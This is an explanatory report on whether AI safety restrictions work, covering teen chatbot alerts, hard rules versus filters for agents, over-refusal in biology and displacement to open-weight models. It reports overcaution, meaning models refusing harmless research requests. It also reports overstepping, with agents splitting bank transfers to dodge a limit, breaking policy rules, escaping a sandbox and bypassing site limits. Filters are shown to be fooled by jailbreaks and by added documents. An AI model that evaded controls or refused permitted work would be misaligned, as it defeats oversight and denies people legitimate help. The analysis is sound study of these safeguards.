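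The models in these studies have since been replaced, so the exact scores are weak evidence about today's products. McBain and colleagues also asked single questions rather than holding long conversations, which give a chatbot more clues but also more chances to go wrong. Restrictions seem to work best when users state the danger outright, which many people in distress don't do. That pattern is still useful for deciding what to test.

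### Character.AI removes the chat

Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, tried a much stricter approach. On 29 October 2025, facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours of it a day until then. Teenagers could still do other things on the service, such as make videos and interactive stories. The company said it would identify under-18s with its own age-estimation software and an outside verification service.

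Character.AI's ban avoids the hardest problem with ChatGPT's restrictions, because a companion that isn't available can't miss a crisis or encourage dependence. But the ban also takes away whatever comfort a lonely teenager got from the companion, and cutting off a strong attachment within four weeks may itself be distressing. Character.AI seemed to recognise this, since it phased the chat out. The ban's effect depends on the age check, and a teenager who passes as an adult avoids the ban but also loses the other protections designed for minors.

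Counting the accounts that lost access doesn't measure whether teenagers were better off. In 2019, China imposed a similar restriction on video games, limiting under-18s to 90 minutes of online play on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after the rule and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. Their data did not include players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a reduction among children. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a strict rule changed behaviour just because it took effect.

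Because Character.AI's ban has a clear date and a clear age limit, researchers could compare the sleep, loneliness and self-harm of 17-year-old and 18-year-old users in the six months before and after 25 November 2025. This would require Character.AI to have recruited users before they left, or to help researchers contact them afterwards.

### When parents trust the alerts

A restriction that works a little could still leave a child less safe if it makes parents less watchful. Suppose a parent would notice 40% of crises without help, and alerts independently catch 20%. Together they catch 52%. If the parent relies on the alerts and notices only 25%, the total falls back to 40%, the same as without alerts. If the parent notices less than 25%, the child is less safe than with no alerts at all.

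In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) argues that OpenAI's marketing creates this danger. Fowler works with the institute, so this is not an independent opinion, but some of the details support it. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August but did not turn them on until 10 September. During those three weeks, a parent who had read the announcement might have taken the absence of an alert as good news. The institute also found that ChatGPT told a 16-year-old with a linked account that it would not contact their parents, even though alerts were on. A teenager who believes this and later learns it is false may stop confiding in anyone.

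Research on medicine bottles suggests that the worry that chatbot alerts will make parents less watchful is real but shouldn't be decisive. In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi argued that child-resistant caps had not reduced aspirin poisonings as expected, partly because parents became careless and left bottles open or within reach. But in 1996 Gregory Rodgers estimated that such packaging had cut children's deaths from swallowing prescription drugs by about 45%. Parents' carelessness can reduce a safety measure's benefit without eliminating it, and whether it would eliminate the benefit of chatbot alerts depends on how well the alerts work. No published study has measured whether parents who link accounts check on their children less. OpenAI or the institute could find out by surveying parents before and after they link accounts.

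### Measuring injuries instead of replies

The tests of ChatGPT and the other chatbots all measured replies or alerts, not injuries or deaths. They therefore don't show whether a parent who got an alert helped, or whether a better reply prevented a suicide attempt.

Suicide is too rare among teenagers for an ordinary trial to test whether restrictions prevent it. Roughly 8 in 100,000 American teenagers die by suicide each year. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10% reduction, a trial would need about 19 million teenagers in each group, and the United States has only about 21 million people aged 13 to 17. Suicide attempts that need medical treatment are far more common. In recent national surveys, between 2% and 3% of high school students reported one in the past year. If the rate without restrictions were 2.5%, a trial could detect a 10% reduction with the same chance of success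 using about 58,000 students per group.

In the most practical version, researchers would enrol families when they link their accounts, with the consent of both parent and child. When a teenager's conversation suggested a crisis, the researchers would randomly assign the family to the existing alert or to a stronger one, perhaps a phone call within 15 minutes. (The institute has tested mental health apps for teenagers that do this.) No family would get less protection than it has now. Researchers would ask about self-harm after one and three months, and check hospital records where families agreed. If 10% of these teenagers would otherwise need treatment for self-harm within three months, about 3,200 in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 8%.

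Such a trial would also have to look for harm. An alert could set off an argument, or put a child in danger from an abusive parent, as one of the institute's test characters feared. Researchers would need to record whether teenagers ran away, experienced violence at home or stopped using their linked accounts. An independent board should be able to halt the trial early.

OpenAI has some experience measuring how ChatGPT affects its users. In 2025, it and researchers at MIT ran a four-week randomised study that measured loneliness and emotional dependence in almost 1,000 adults using different versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI also introduced its features for teenagers gradually. If it had randomly chosen which teenagers got them first, and asked those who agreed to take part how they were doing a few weeks later, it could have learned whether the features helped.

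## Whether restrictions reduce failures by AI agents at work

An AI agent can do harm directly, for example by refunding the wrong customer or deleting a patient's record, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. But an agent has to go through other software to do these things, and a business can set that software to block them.

### Filters and hard rules

Suppose an airline uses an agent to handle bookings and doesn't want it to cancel flights that have already departed. The airline can put this rule in the agent's instructions and trust the model to obey. It can add a filter, usually another language model, that reads each proposed action and judges whether it looks unsafe. Or it can change the cancellation software so that it checks the departure time and rejects the request if the plane has left.

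The check on the departure time is a hard rule, which makes a forbidden action impossible rather than unlikely. A customer with a moving story may persuade the agent and get past the filter, but can't change the departure time being checked.

Hard rules take several forms. The airline can block the agent from opening other passengers' bookings. It can require the customer to press a confirmation button, so that the agent can't just report that the customer agreed. It can lock every other tool until the customer has logged in. Software engineers have long used such checks to limit what people and ordinary programs can do.

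The guarantee covers only what the rule specifies and only the routes it checks. An agent that can edit the booking database directly could get around the cancellation check. The software that enforces a rule can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face.

### Hard rules in three simulated jobs

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handled airline bookings, acted as a car's voice assistant or worked with electronic medical records. Every agent had the rules in its instructions. In some runs, software only recorded violations, while in others it rejected any action that broke an enforceable rule and told the agent why.

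| Job and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without hard rules | Tasks completed without hard rules | Tasks completed with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records with a manipulative user, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

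Without hard rules, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one rule that software could have enforced, depending on the condition. The highest figure came from an extra version of the medical test, in which a manipulative user faced an agent that could send almost any request to the records system. Even without hard rules, replacing that general access with eight specific tools cut the violation rate on ordinary medical tasks from 39% to 23%.

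With hard rules in place, no run broke an enforceable requirement, because the software rejected every action that would have counted as a violation. This result was guaranteed by the design, so it does not show whether the agents behaved better. The car assistant provides a better measure, because its benchmark also scores compliance with the rest of the policy, partly using a language model as judge. That score rose from 83% to 97%, so some violations remained.

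In this study, agents completed more tasks with the rules in every comparison, although the gains on airline bookings could easily be due to chance. This counts against the common objection that such rules stop agents from finishing legitimate work. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped. An agent blocked from cancelling the wrong booking learns why and can try something else, instead of finishing the job badly.

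Better models also break fewer rules. GPT-5 broke fewer than GPT-4o, and today's best models would probably do better than either. But an agent that broke a rule in only 1% of 10,000 daily bookings would still break it 100 times a day. If the rule is simple enough for software to check, it makes little sense to accept even that many violations.

### Requirements that software can't check

Hong and colleagues judged that software could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 relevant requirements for the three jobs. Only five of the 93 needed anything more complicated than checking a request's details, fixing its format, asking the user to confirm or showing a standard message.

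The share of requirements that could be enforced ranged from 17 of 18 for the car assistant to 34 of 57 for medical records. The medical figure is the least certain because language models wrote those requirements. The researchers left ten of the enforceable medical rules, such as which dosage units suit which drug, out of their experiment because they lacked the expertise to write them. A hospital could supply that knowledge, but it would have to pay someone to write it down and keep it current.

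The 74% probably doesn't carry over to agents with broader jobs. Nobody can list in advance everything that an agent with control of a whole computer should not do. The researchers reviewed 80 safety benchmarks for agents and found that 49 had no stated safety requirements and another 19 had only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Five had checkable rules that applied across tasks, and all five were for agents with a narrow job.

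The requirements that were hard to enforce mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One was that the airline's agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Software could block the compensation tool until the customer typed the word "compensation", but then a customer who asked for "some money for the trouble" would get nothing. A business has to choose between that and an agent that sometimes compensates customers who didn't ask.

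Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose four questions for deciding where a requirement belongs:

- Can the software see the action before or as it happens?
- Is the rule clear enough to apply automatically?
- Can the software step in early enough to reduce the risk without ruining the task?
- If enforcement fails, will the records show what happened?

A limit on payments meets the test's first three criteria, so software can enforce it immediately. "Don't mislead the client" fails the second criterion and usually needs a person's judgement. Koch and Wellbrock derived the test from 24 existing sources and did not try it on a working system, but it is a sensible way to separate policies that can become rules from those that can't.

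### What filters miss

Businesses need filters or people to enforce the requirements that hard rules can't cover. *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 275 harmful professional tasks. In one, a law firm wants a memo that plays down a company's possible privacy violations, because the company pays the firm well. Removing a permission doesn't help, because the agent needs the same tools to write an honest memo.

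Agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved unsafely in 22% of the tasks and those based on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 76%, with six other models in between. The researchers then tried two specialised filter models on the instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 50.5% of the harmful ones, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 10.9%. Three general-purpose models caught between 88% and 92% when the researchers asked them to judge the instructions and defined the kinds of harm to look for. However, running a large model as a judge costs more than running a small filter.

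A model can recognise a harmful instruction and still carry it out. Even without the definitions, GPT-5-mini identified 82% of the harmful instructions when asked to judge them, but it avoided the harm in only 44% when working as an agent. Telling the agent in its instructions to refuse anything unsafe, unethical or illegal reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10%. A separate check before the work starts therefore seems worth having, even if it uses the same model as the agent.

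Adding text that has nothing to do with safety can also change whether a filter flags a request or reply. Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and adds them to the user's request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that added five harmless Wikipedia extracts to each of 6,795 harmful requests. Across five filter models, the extracts reversed the classification of about 11% of requests and 8% of replies.

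When added documents reversed a filter's judgment of a harmful request, an average of 72% of the reversals went from right to wrong. A single document was enough to produce most of the effect. When the test was repeated with harmless requests that filters often block by mistake, most of the reversals were corrections. The filters seemed to treat encyclopedic text as a sign of safety, which made them more accurate on these harmless requests but less accurate on harmful ones.

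The attempted fixes did little. Letting one model reason for longer cut its reversals by about half a percentage point on requests and 1.5 points on replies. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced reversals in several cases, but for four of the five models it raised the share of remaining reversals on harmful requests that changed a correct judgment to a wrong one.

She and colleagues did not test agents, but agents constantly read emails, files and web pages, so their filters may face the same problem more often. An agent and its filter are also likely to make correlated mistakes if they read the same misleading material. A rule that checks a departure time would not be misled this way, because it doesn't read the documents.

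### Robots in a simulated house

Hard rules did much worse in a setting with more ways to go wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six protective systems on household robots in a simulator. They used 300 dangerous instructions, covering hazards such as fire and poisoning, and disguised them with five kinds of jailbreak. They also gave the robots 300 safe chores. These results are for robots running on GPT-4o:

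| Protection | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | None |
| AgentSpec, which uses only fixed rules | 36% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, a filter, checking the text of the instruction | 20% | 3% |
| RoboSafe, which checks each action against conditions written by a language model | 6% | 91% |

AgentSpec gave the least protection of the six. Its rules add almost no overhead, and the robot completed 64% of its safe chores, compared with 65% without protection. But there are probably more ways to start a fire in a kitchen than to misuse an airline's cancellation tool, and someone has to think of each hazard before writing a rule against it.

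RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it did so by stopping nearly everything. Its robot completed only 11% of the safe chores and took more than four times as long. RoboSafe is classed as a rule-based system, but a language model writes its conditions, so, like a filter, it tends to mistake harmless actions for dangerous ones.

The Llama Guard filter prevented more harm than the fixed rules without blocking more safe instructions. When the researchers also gave it the robot's camera image, the share of attacks it missed rose from 40% to 54%. Wang and colleagues suspect that a picture of an ordinary kitchen made the instruction look less harmful, as the Wikipedia extracts may have done for text filters.

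Together with the office experiments, this suggests that the choice between rules and filters should depend on the job. Rules work well when an agent has a few tools and the business knows what it wants to forbid. An agent working in a house or on an employee's computer would probably need rules for the worst known hazards and a filter for the rest, and the business should expect to miss some hazards.

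### When an agent keeps attempting what it can't do

A hard rule can stop a harmful action without changing the model's tendency to attempt it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) studied this in a simulated bank that allowed transfers of up to $1,000 and banned customers from splitting larger sums to get around the limit. Each model received the same requests in three versions of the test. In the first, it could only talk. In the second, it could make transfers, but software blocked any violation. In the third, it could make transfers, and software recorded violations but let them through.

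Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, never endorsed a violation when it could only reply in text, but it often attempted one once it had the transfer tool. On requests that first required some arithmetic, the model attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs when the software blocked violations. It completed a prohibited transfer in 41% of runs when the software allowed violations.

The block stopped every prohibited transfer it faced, because the simulation assumed perfect detection. The 41% comes from separate runs with no block, so the figures don't show that the block missed half of the attempts. The paper treats the gap between the two figures as violations that enforcement suppressed, but enforcement can't explain why an agent completed fewer violations in runs where nothing was enforced.

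The 41% is the better estimate of the block's effect, because it is the violation rate without a block. By that estimate, the block prevented about 41 completed violations per 100 runs. A bank that counted all 82 blocked attempts as prevented violations would have overstated the benefit by a factor of two.

Blocked attempts are still worth recording, as near misses are in aviation. Suppose two banks each report that their agents made no prohibited transfers last year. At the first bank the agent never attempted any, while at the second it attempted 82 for every 100 requests and software blocked them all. If both banks add a new payment system and forget to install that software on it, the second bank is in much more danger. A count of completed violations would not show this difference, but a log of blocked attempts would.

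Agents can also find actions that a rule allows but its author would have forbidden. In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer, and the agent, with no block in place, split it into two transfers of $1,000. The bank's written policy banned splitting transfers this way, but software that checked only the size of each transfer would have approved both. The bank would need a rule that adds up recent transfers, and possibly another for money sent through several accounts.

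This complicates the encouraging result from Hong and colleagues, whose agents did more useful work because they tried again after a rejection. An agent that tries again may find a permitted way to do the job or a way around the rule. A business should therefore look at what its agents do after a block, as well as how often blocks occur. It can also test an agent in a copy of its systems with the rules turned off, to see what would happen if a rule were missing.

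The exact rates are weak evidence about current agents because Yu and colleagues tested only two models, both old by 2026, and wrote some of the requests to put the models under pressure. Llama 3.1's violation rate ranged from 12% to 85% depending on how the request was framed. Mistral 7B attempted violations on none of the plainest requests but on 76% of those that disguised a transfer as an internal adjustment.

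### Which tools get the safeguards

The simplest hard rule is to disconnect the agent. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Most organisations want to keep their AI tools running, so they have to decide which ones need safeguards.

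The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health system, made that decision tool by tool. Federal policy requires agencies to identify "high-impact" uses of AI, including diagnosis and treatment, and to manage their risks. VA gave this label to Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to appointments and drafts medical notes. The tool therefore became subject to requirements such as testing before deployment, continuing monitoring and extra human oversight.

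VA did not put the label on two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, although staff used them for similar work. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes. These tools draft text and don't act on their own, but a mistake in a medical note can still affect treatment.

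VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine links to existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that may end up in a patient's record. The leaders also had official encouragement to move quickly, since the same federal memo that requires safeguards directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One leader described the aim as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level".

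In the leaders' defense, a tool that only drafts appointment notes is much easier to test than one that staff can use for anything. But safeguarding only the tools that are easiest to test leaves the more unpredictable ones with the least protection. The missing label kept the policy from applying in the first place, so this isn't quite decoupling.

VA also had no good way to learn whether the chat tools were causing errors. Its patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year but had no category for AI. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. Staff might have reported an AI error under its outcome, such as a wrong dose, without knowing or saying that AI had written the note. VA couldn't identify which records staff had written with AI.

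That silence is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of sentences contained invented information, and 44% of those errors were serious enough to affect a patient's care if nobody corrected them. At those rates, and if errors are independent, a 20-sentence note has about a 12% chance of containing at least one serious error before a clinician checks it. VA's tools may make more or fewer errors, and clinicians presumably catch many of them. The inspectors described a risk to patients and did not report that anyone had been harmed.

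VA accepted two of the inspectors' recommendations and a third in principle. By April 2027 it plans to set requirements for clinical use of the chat tools, including testing and monitoring, and to train staff to report AI-related safety events. It is also working with the Defense Department to add an AI category to the reporting system they share. The category will help only if the person filing a report knows that AI was involved. VA could have its chat tools mark the text they produce, but the mark would have to stay with the text when a clinician pastes it into a patient's record. Marking would also let researchers compare corrections to AI-drafted notes with corrections to other notes.

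## What restrictions cost, and where blocked users go

A restriction can block everything it was meant to block and still do little good overall. It may also stop useful work, people seeking to misuse the system may get the same help from another one, and people who feel protected may take less care.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. XSTest, the first benchmark for it, has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, and found that leading models now score near the maximum on older over-refusal tests. OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that earlier models tended to refuse, was still difficult. When Claude Opus 5 was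 tested on it, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused nearly three-quarters of the rejections, and retraining the model to be less cautious wouldn't have prevented those blocks.

The problem is much worse in biology. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. In one task, the model has to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin, depending on the version. Only the target changes, so the benchmark can show whether a model responds to the danger or just to the subject. The researchers gave each task to 19 models five times. They also wrote 15 prompts that openly asked for something harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose.

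| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, most dangerous targets | Refused, openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 95% | 100% |

Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless targets from its refusal rate on the most dangerous ones. Grok scores highest, at 0.79, and Gemini scores only 0.13. But the prompts about dangerous targets describe legitimate research, and a vaccine developer might well send one. If only openly harmful requests should be refused, Gemini's score rises to 0.92, close to Grok's 0.97. Whether Gemini refuses too little depends on who should be allowed to use AI models for research on dangerous pathogens, and a benchmark can't determine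 that.

The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is harder to defend. Refusals on harmless targets more than doubled, while refusals on the most dangerous ones were already at 100% and could not rise. Anthropic could reply that a wider filter may catch dangerous requests disguised as routine research, which RefusalBench doesn't test because it contains no jailbreaks.

Refusals do more damage when an agent runs a long job. If a drug-design workflow has ten steps and the model has an independent 5% chance of refusing each one, only about 60% of runs finish. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of such workflows in which three of six leading models refused every task.

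An average over all users hides most of this burden. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Claude Fable 5 sessions involved no "fallback", its term for switching to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports two outside tests. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, while Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. These figures are compatible because most people rarely ask about either subject. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on harmless requests in general.

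### Professionals who were blocked

In the best-known case, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026, according to The Next Web's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The brief account doesn't include what the researchers asked or whether the block delayed anything. It is also unclear how they were using Claude, because the CDC's parent department had earlier told its employees to stop, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. The case is reasonable evidence that the filters blocked public health work, but not that anyone became ill as a result.

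Fable 5's launch affected far more people. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers because Anthropic rerouted questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in a model it was promoting for drug discovery. The filter also caught everyday questions about symptoms and lab results until Anthropic narrowed it in August.

Anthropic says it released Fable 5 with the original filter because building a more precise one first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also argues that dangerous and useful biology are hard to tell apart. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a filter can't distinguish medicine from poison-making based on that step alone. So Anthropic deliberately has the filter catch some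 requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

Biologists who hit the filter still got an answer from an Opus model, so they were no worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. This is a decent argument for a temporary filter, but it weakens the longer the filter stays, since a researcher at a company with a more permissive AI model can pull ahead. It also helps that Anthropic kept adjusting its restrictions. Anthropic reports that a later version, Fable 5.1, allows some searches for software vulnerabilities, a routine part of defensive security work.

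### Letting verified users through

Developers try to avoid this tradeoff with trusted-access schemes, which consider the user as well as the request. Applicants show who they are and what work they do, and the developer then relaxes some filters for their accounts. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists one scheme for life scientists and another for security teams. In principle, such schemes can reduce the filters' false positives without loosening them for anonymous users.

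The results so far are mostly anecdotes. HLTH (2026) reports that researchers with access to Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug discovery, but Anthropic selected those examples. They suggest that access is valuable to the people who get it, but don't show how many applicants the company turns away or how long applicants wait. Access to the strongest models has also come slowly. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic said that biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models, and that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government. A more useful report would give the number of applications, the approval rate, the median wait, and how often approved users still hit a filter.

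Developers can verify a user's identity more easily than their intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before he could be tried, but if the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any check of professional credentials. Developers therefore still have to monitor verified accounts.

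In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research that it had disrupted, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The researchers had evaded geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve have to hide their location to use Claude at all, so hiding it is weaker evidence of bad intent than hiding the purpose of their work.

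Some experts want tighter restrictions. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, has shared dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and wants companies to reserve more biological information for approved users. That position is easier to accept if approval is quick and open to people outside famous institutions. If approval takes three months, many researchers will use something else.

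### Moving to another model

Displacement is often easy for researchers and misusers alike, because some models refuse very little to begin with. On RefusalBench's 15 openly harmful prompts, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 each refused once in 75 attempts. All three have public weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without an account. (The benchmark measured whether the models refused, not whether their answers would have worked.)

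Removing refusals from an open-weight model takes little effort. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. Kimi K2.6, the strictest model on RefusalBench, also has public weights, so its refusals mainly affect people who don't remove them.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data is a more durable option. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with dangerous biology for a small model, which still had not learned the material after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. But the model could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and one developer's filtering doesn't affect models that others have already published.

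It is much harder to find out how many blocked users switch to other tools, though many alternatives exist. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making fake images of particular people, nearly all of them women. Users had downloaded these variants about 15 million times. Those downloads show demand for unrestricted tools, but not how many users had first tried a restricted one. The Decoder mentions a study which found that terrorist groups already use every major chatbot, so a ban by one company would probably do little to hinder such a group.

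Evidence from outside AI suggests that displacement is usually partial. After Reddit restricted one toxic community, r/The_Donald, and banned another, r/Incels, both moved to their own websites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) found that both had fewer active users and posts after the move, but that r/The_Donald's remaining users showed more signs of radicalisation. The clearest case of little displacement comes from England and Wales, where annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975 as suppliers removed carbon monoxide from household gas (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988). Most people who would have used gas apparently did not switch to other methods, although these remained available.

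Trying a second chatbot takes about a minute, so people who misuse AI probably switch more often than either example suggests. Restrictions are most likely to prevent switching when they block people who are acting on impulse, or when every popular service has them.

### When only the strongest models can help

Displacement matters less if the model that blocked users switch to is much less useful to them. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of building a biological weapon alone, a 2% chance with the best open-weight model and a 5% chance with the leading closed model. If the closed model blocks the novice and the novice switches to the open one, the chance falls from 5% to 2%. Even if every blocked user switches, the restriction removes three-quarters of the risk that the closed model would have added.

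That benefit lasts only until open-weight models catch up. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated, using an index that combines many benchmarks, that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The gap in late 2026 still seems to be a matter of months. It is larger against models that companies release only to vetted organisations, and it may also be larger in practical laboratory work than on benchmarks, which developers can optimise for.

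A restriction on a leading model therefore delays misuse. Whether a few months' delay justifies the burden on biologists depends on what others do in that time. A government could use the time to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would protect people from misuse of any model. If nobody uses the delay, the restriction postpones the danger without reducing it much.

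Restrictions hardly delay misuse that needs little capability, because free models have been able to write phishing emails and generate fake nude images for years. Restrictions can still deter casual users, as X's limits on Grok's public images probably did, but a committed scammer loses little by switching to a free model.

### Whether protection makes people careless

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced deaths, because people in safer cars drove more dangerously. Later research has mostly found smaller compensation effects. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that seat belt use saved lives and found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks.

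People who know a chatbot has medical safeguards may stop checking its medical advice, much as parents may rely too heavily on alerts. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. Researchers have more often tested whether warnings make people more careful, and the results depend on the warning.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic and estimation problems. Participants answered alone, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw its uncertain parts highlighted, and some got advice that left them to work out the answer. These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally didn't help them tell good advice from bad. A disclaimer that appears under every answer can't help with this because it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

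More specific warnings seem to work better. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. Real models would have to express doubt at the right times to produce the same benefit.

Warnings can also make everything without one look safe. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false news headlines and found that people then rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate, which they called the "implied truth effect". Similarly, a chatbot that visibly blocks some medical questions may lead users to think somebody has vetted the answers it does provide. A company could test this by planting errors in the chatbot's answers, telling a random half of participants about its medical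 filters, and comparing how many errors each group catches.

### Who gets blamed

When a chatbot contributes to a death, there is an identifiable victim and a transcript, and often a lawsuit follows. Fortune (2026) reports that within one month, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide and Florida's attorney general sued the company after two shootings. If a filter delays a treatment by a month, the patients who needed it will never know about the delay and would have nobody to sue.

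Governments also react more strongly to bypassed guardrails than to blocked users. Amazon's chief executive warned White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails, and export controls then took the model offline in June, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The Next Web's article gave the blocked CDC researchers one sentence, under a headline about restrictions that had failed.

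A company can have reason to block too much when its share of the harm from relaxing a filter is larger than its share of the benefit. Suppose relaxing a filter would cause $1 million of expected harm and give users $5 million of benefit, for a net gain of $4 million. If the company bears all of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, but collects only a tenth of the benefit in fees, it loses $1 million to gain $500,000, so it keeps the filter even if its managers care only about money.

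Drug regulators have long faced the same imbalance, because an official who approves a dangerous drug gets more blame than one who delays a good one. The imbalance shifted for AIDS drugs in the late 1980s, when patients protested outside the US Food and Drug Administration and drew attention to the harm caused by delays. Scientists blocked by a chatbot are far less organised, and most can use another model.

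Commercial pressure often discourages restrictions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, so as not to block health researchers. Companies also lose subscribers when a product keeps refusing. The incentive to block too much is therefore probably strongest where few paying customers are affected and a failure would make headlines around the world, as in virology. A company may well restrict too little where a restriction would annoy millions of users, as with companion chatbots.

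Some over-blocking in virology is still justified, because a pandemic could do far more damage than a delayed research project. But a very wide filter is little evidence of why a company adopted it, since a company that fears a pandemic and one that fears a scandal would both install it, and both would lose only a small share of their sales. The company's motive is more likely to show later, in whether it spends money to identify the users it blocks by mistake and restores their access.
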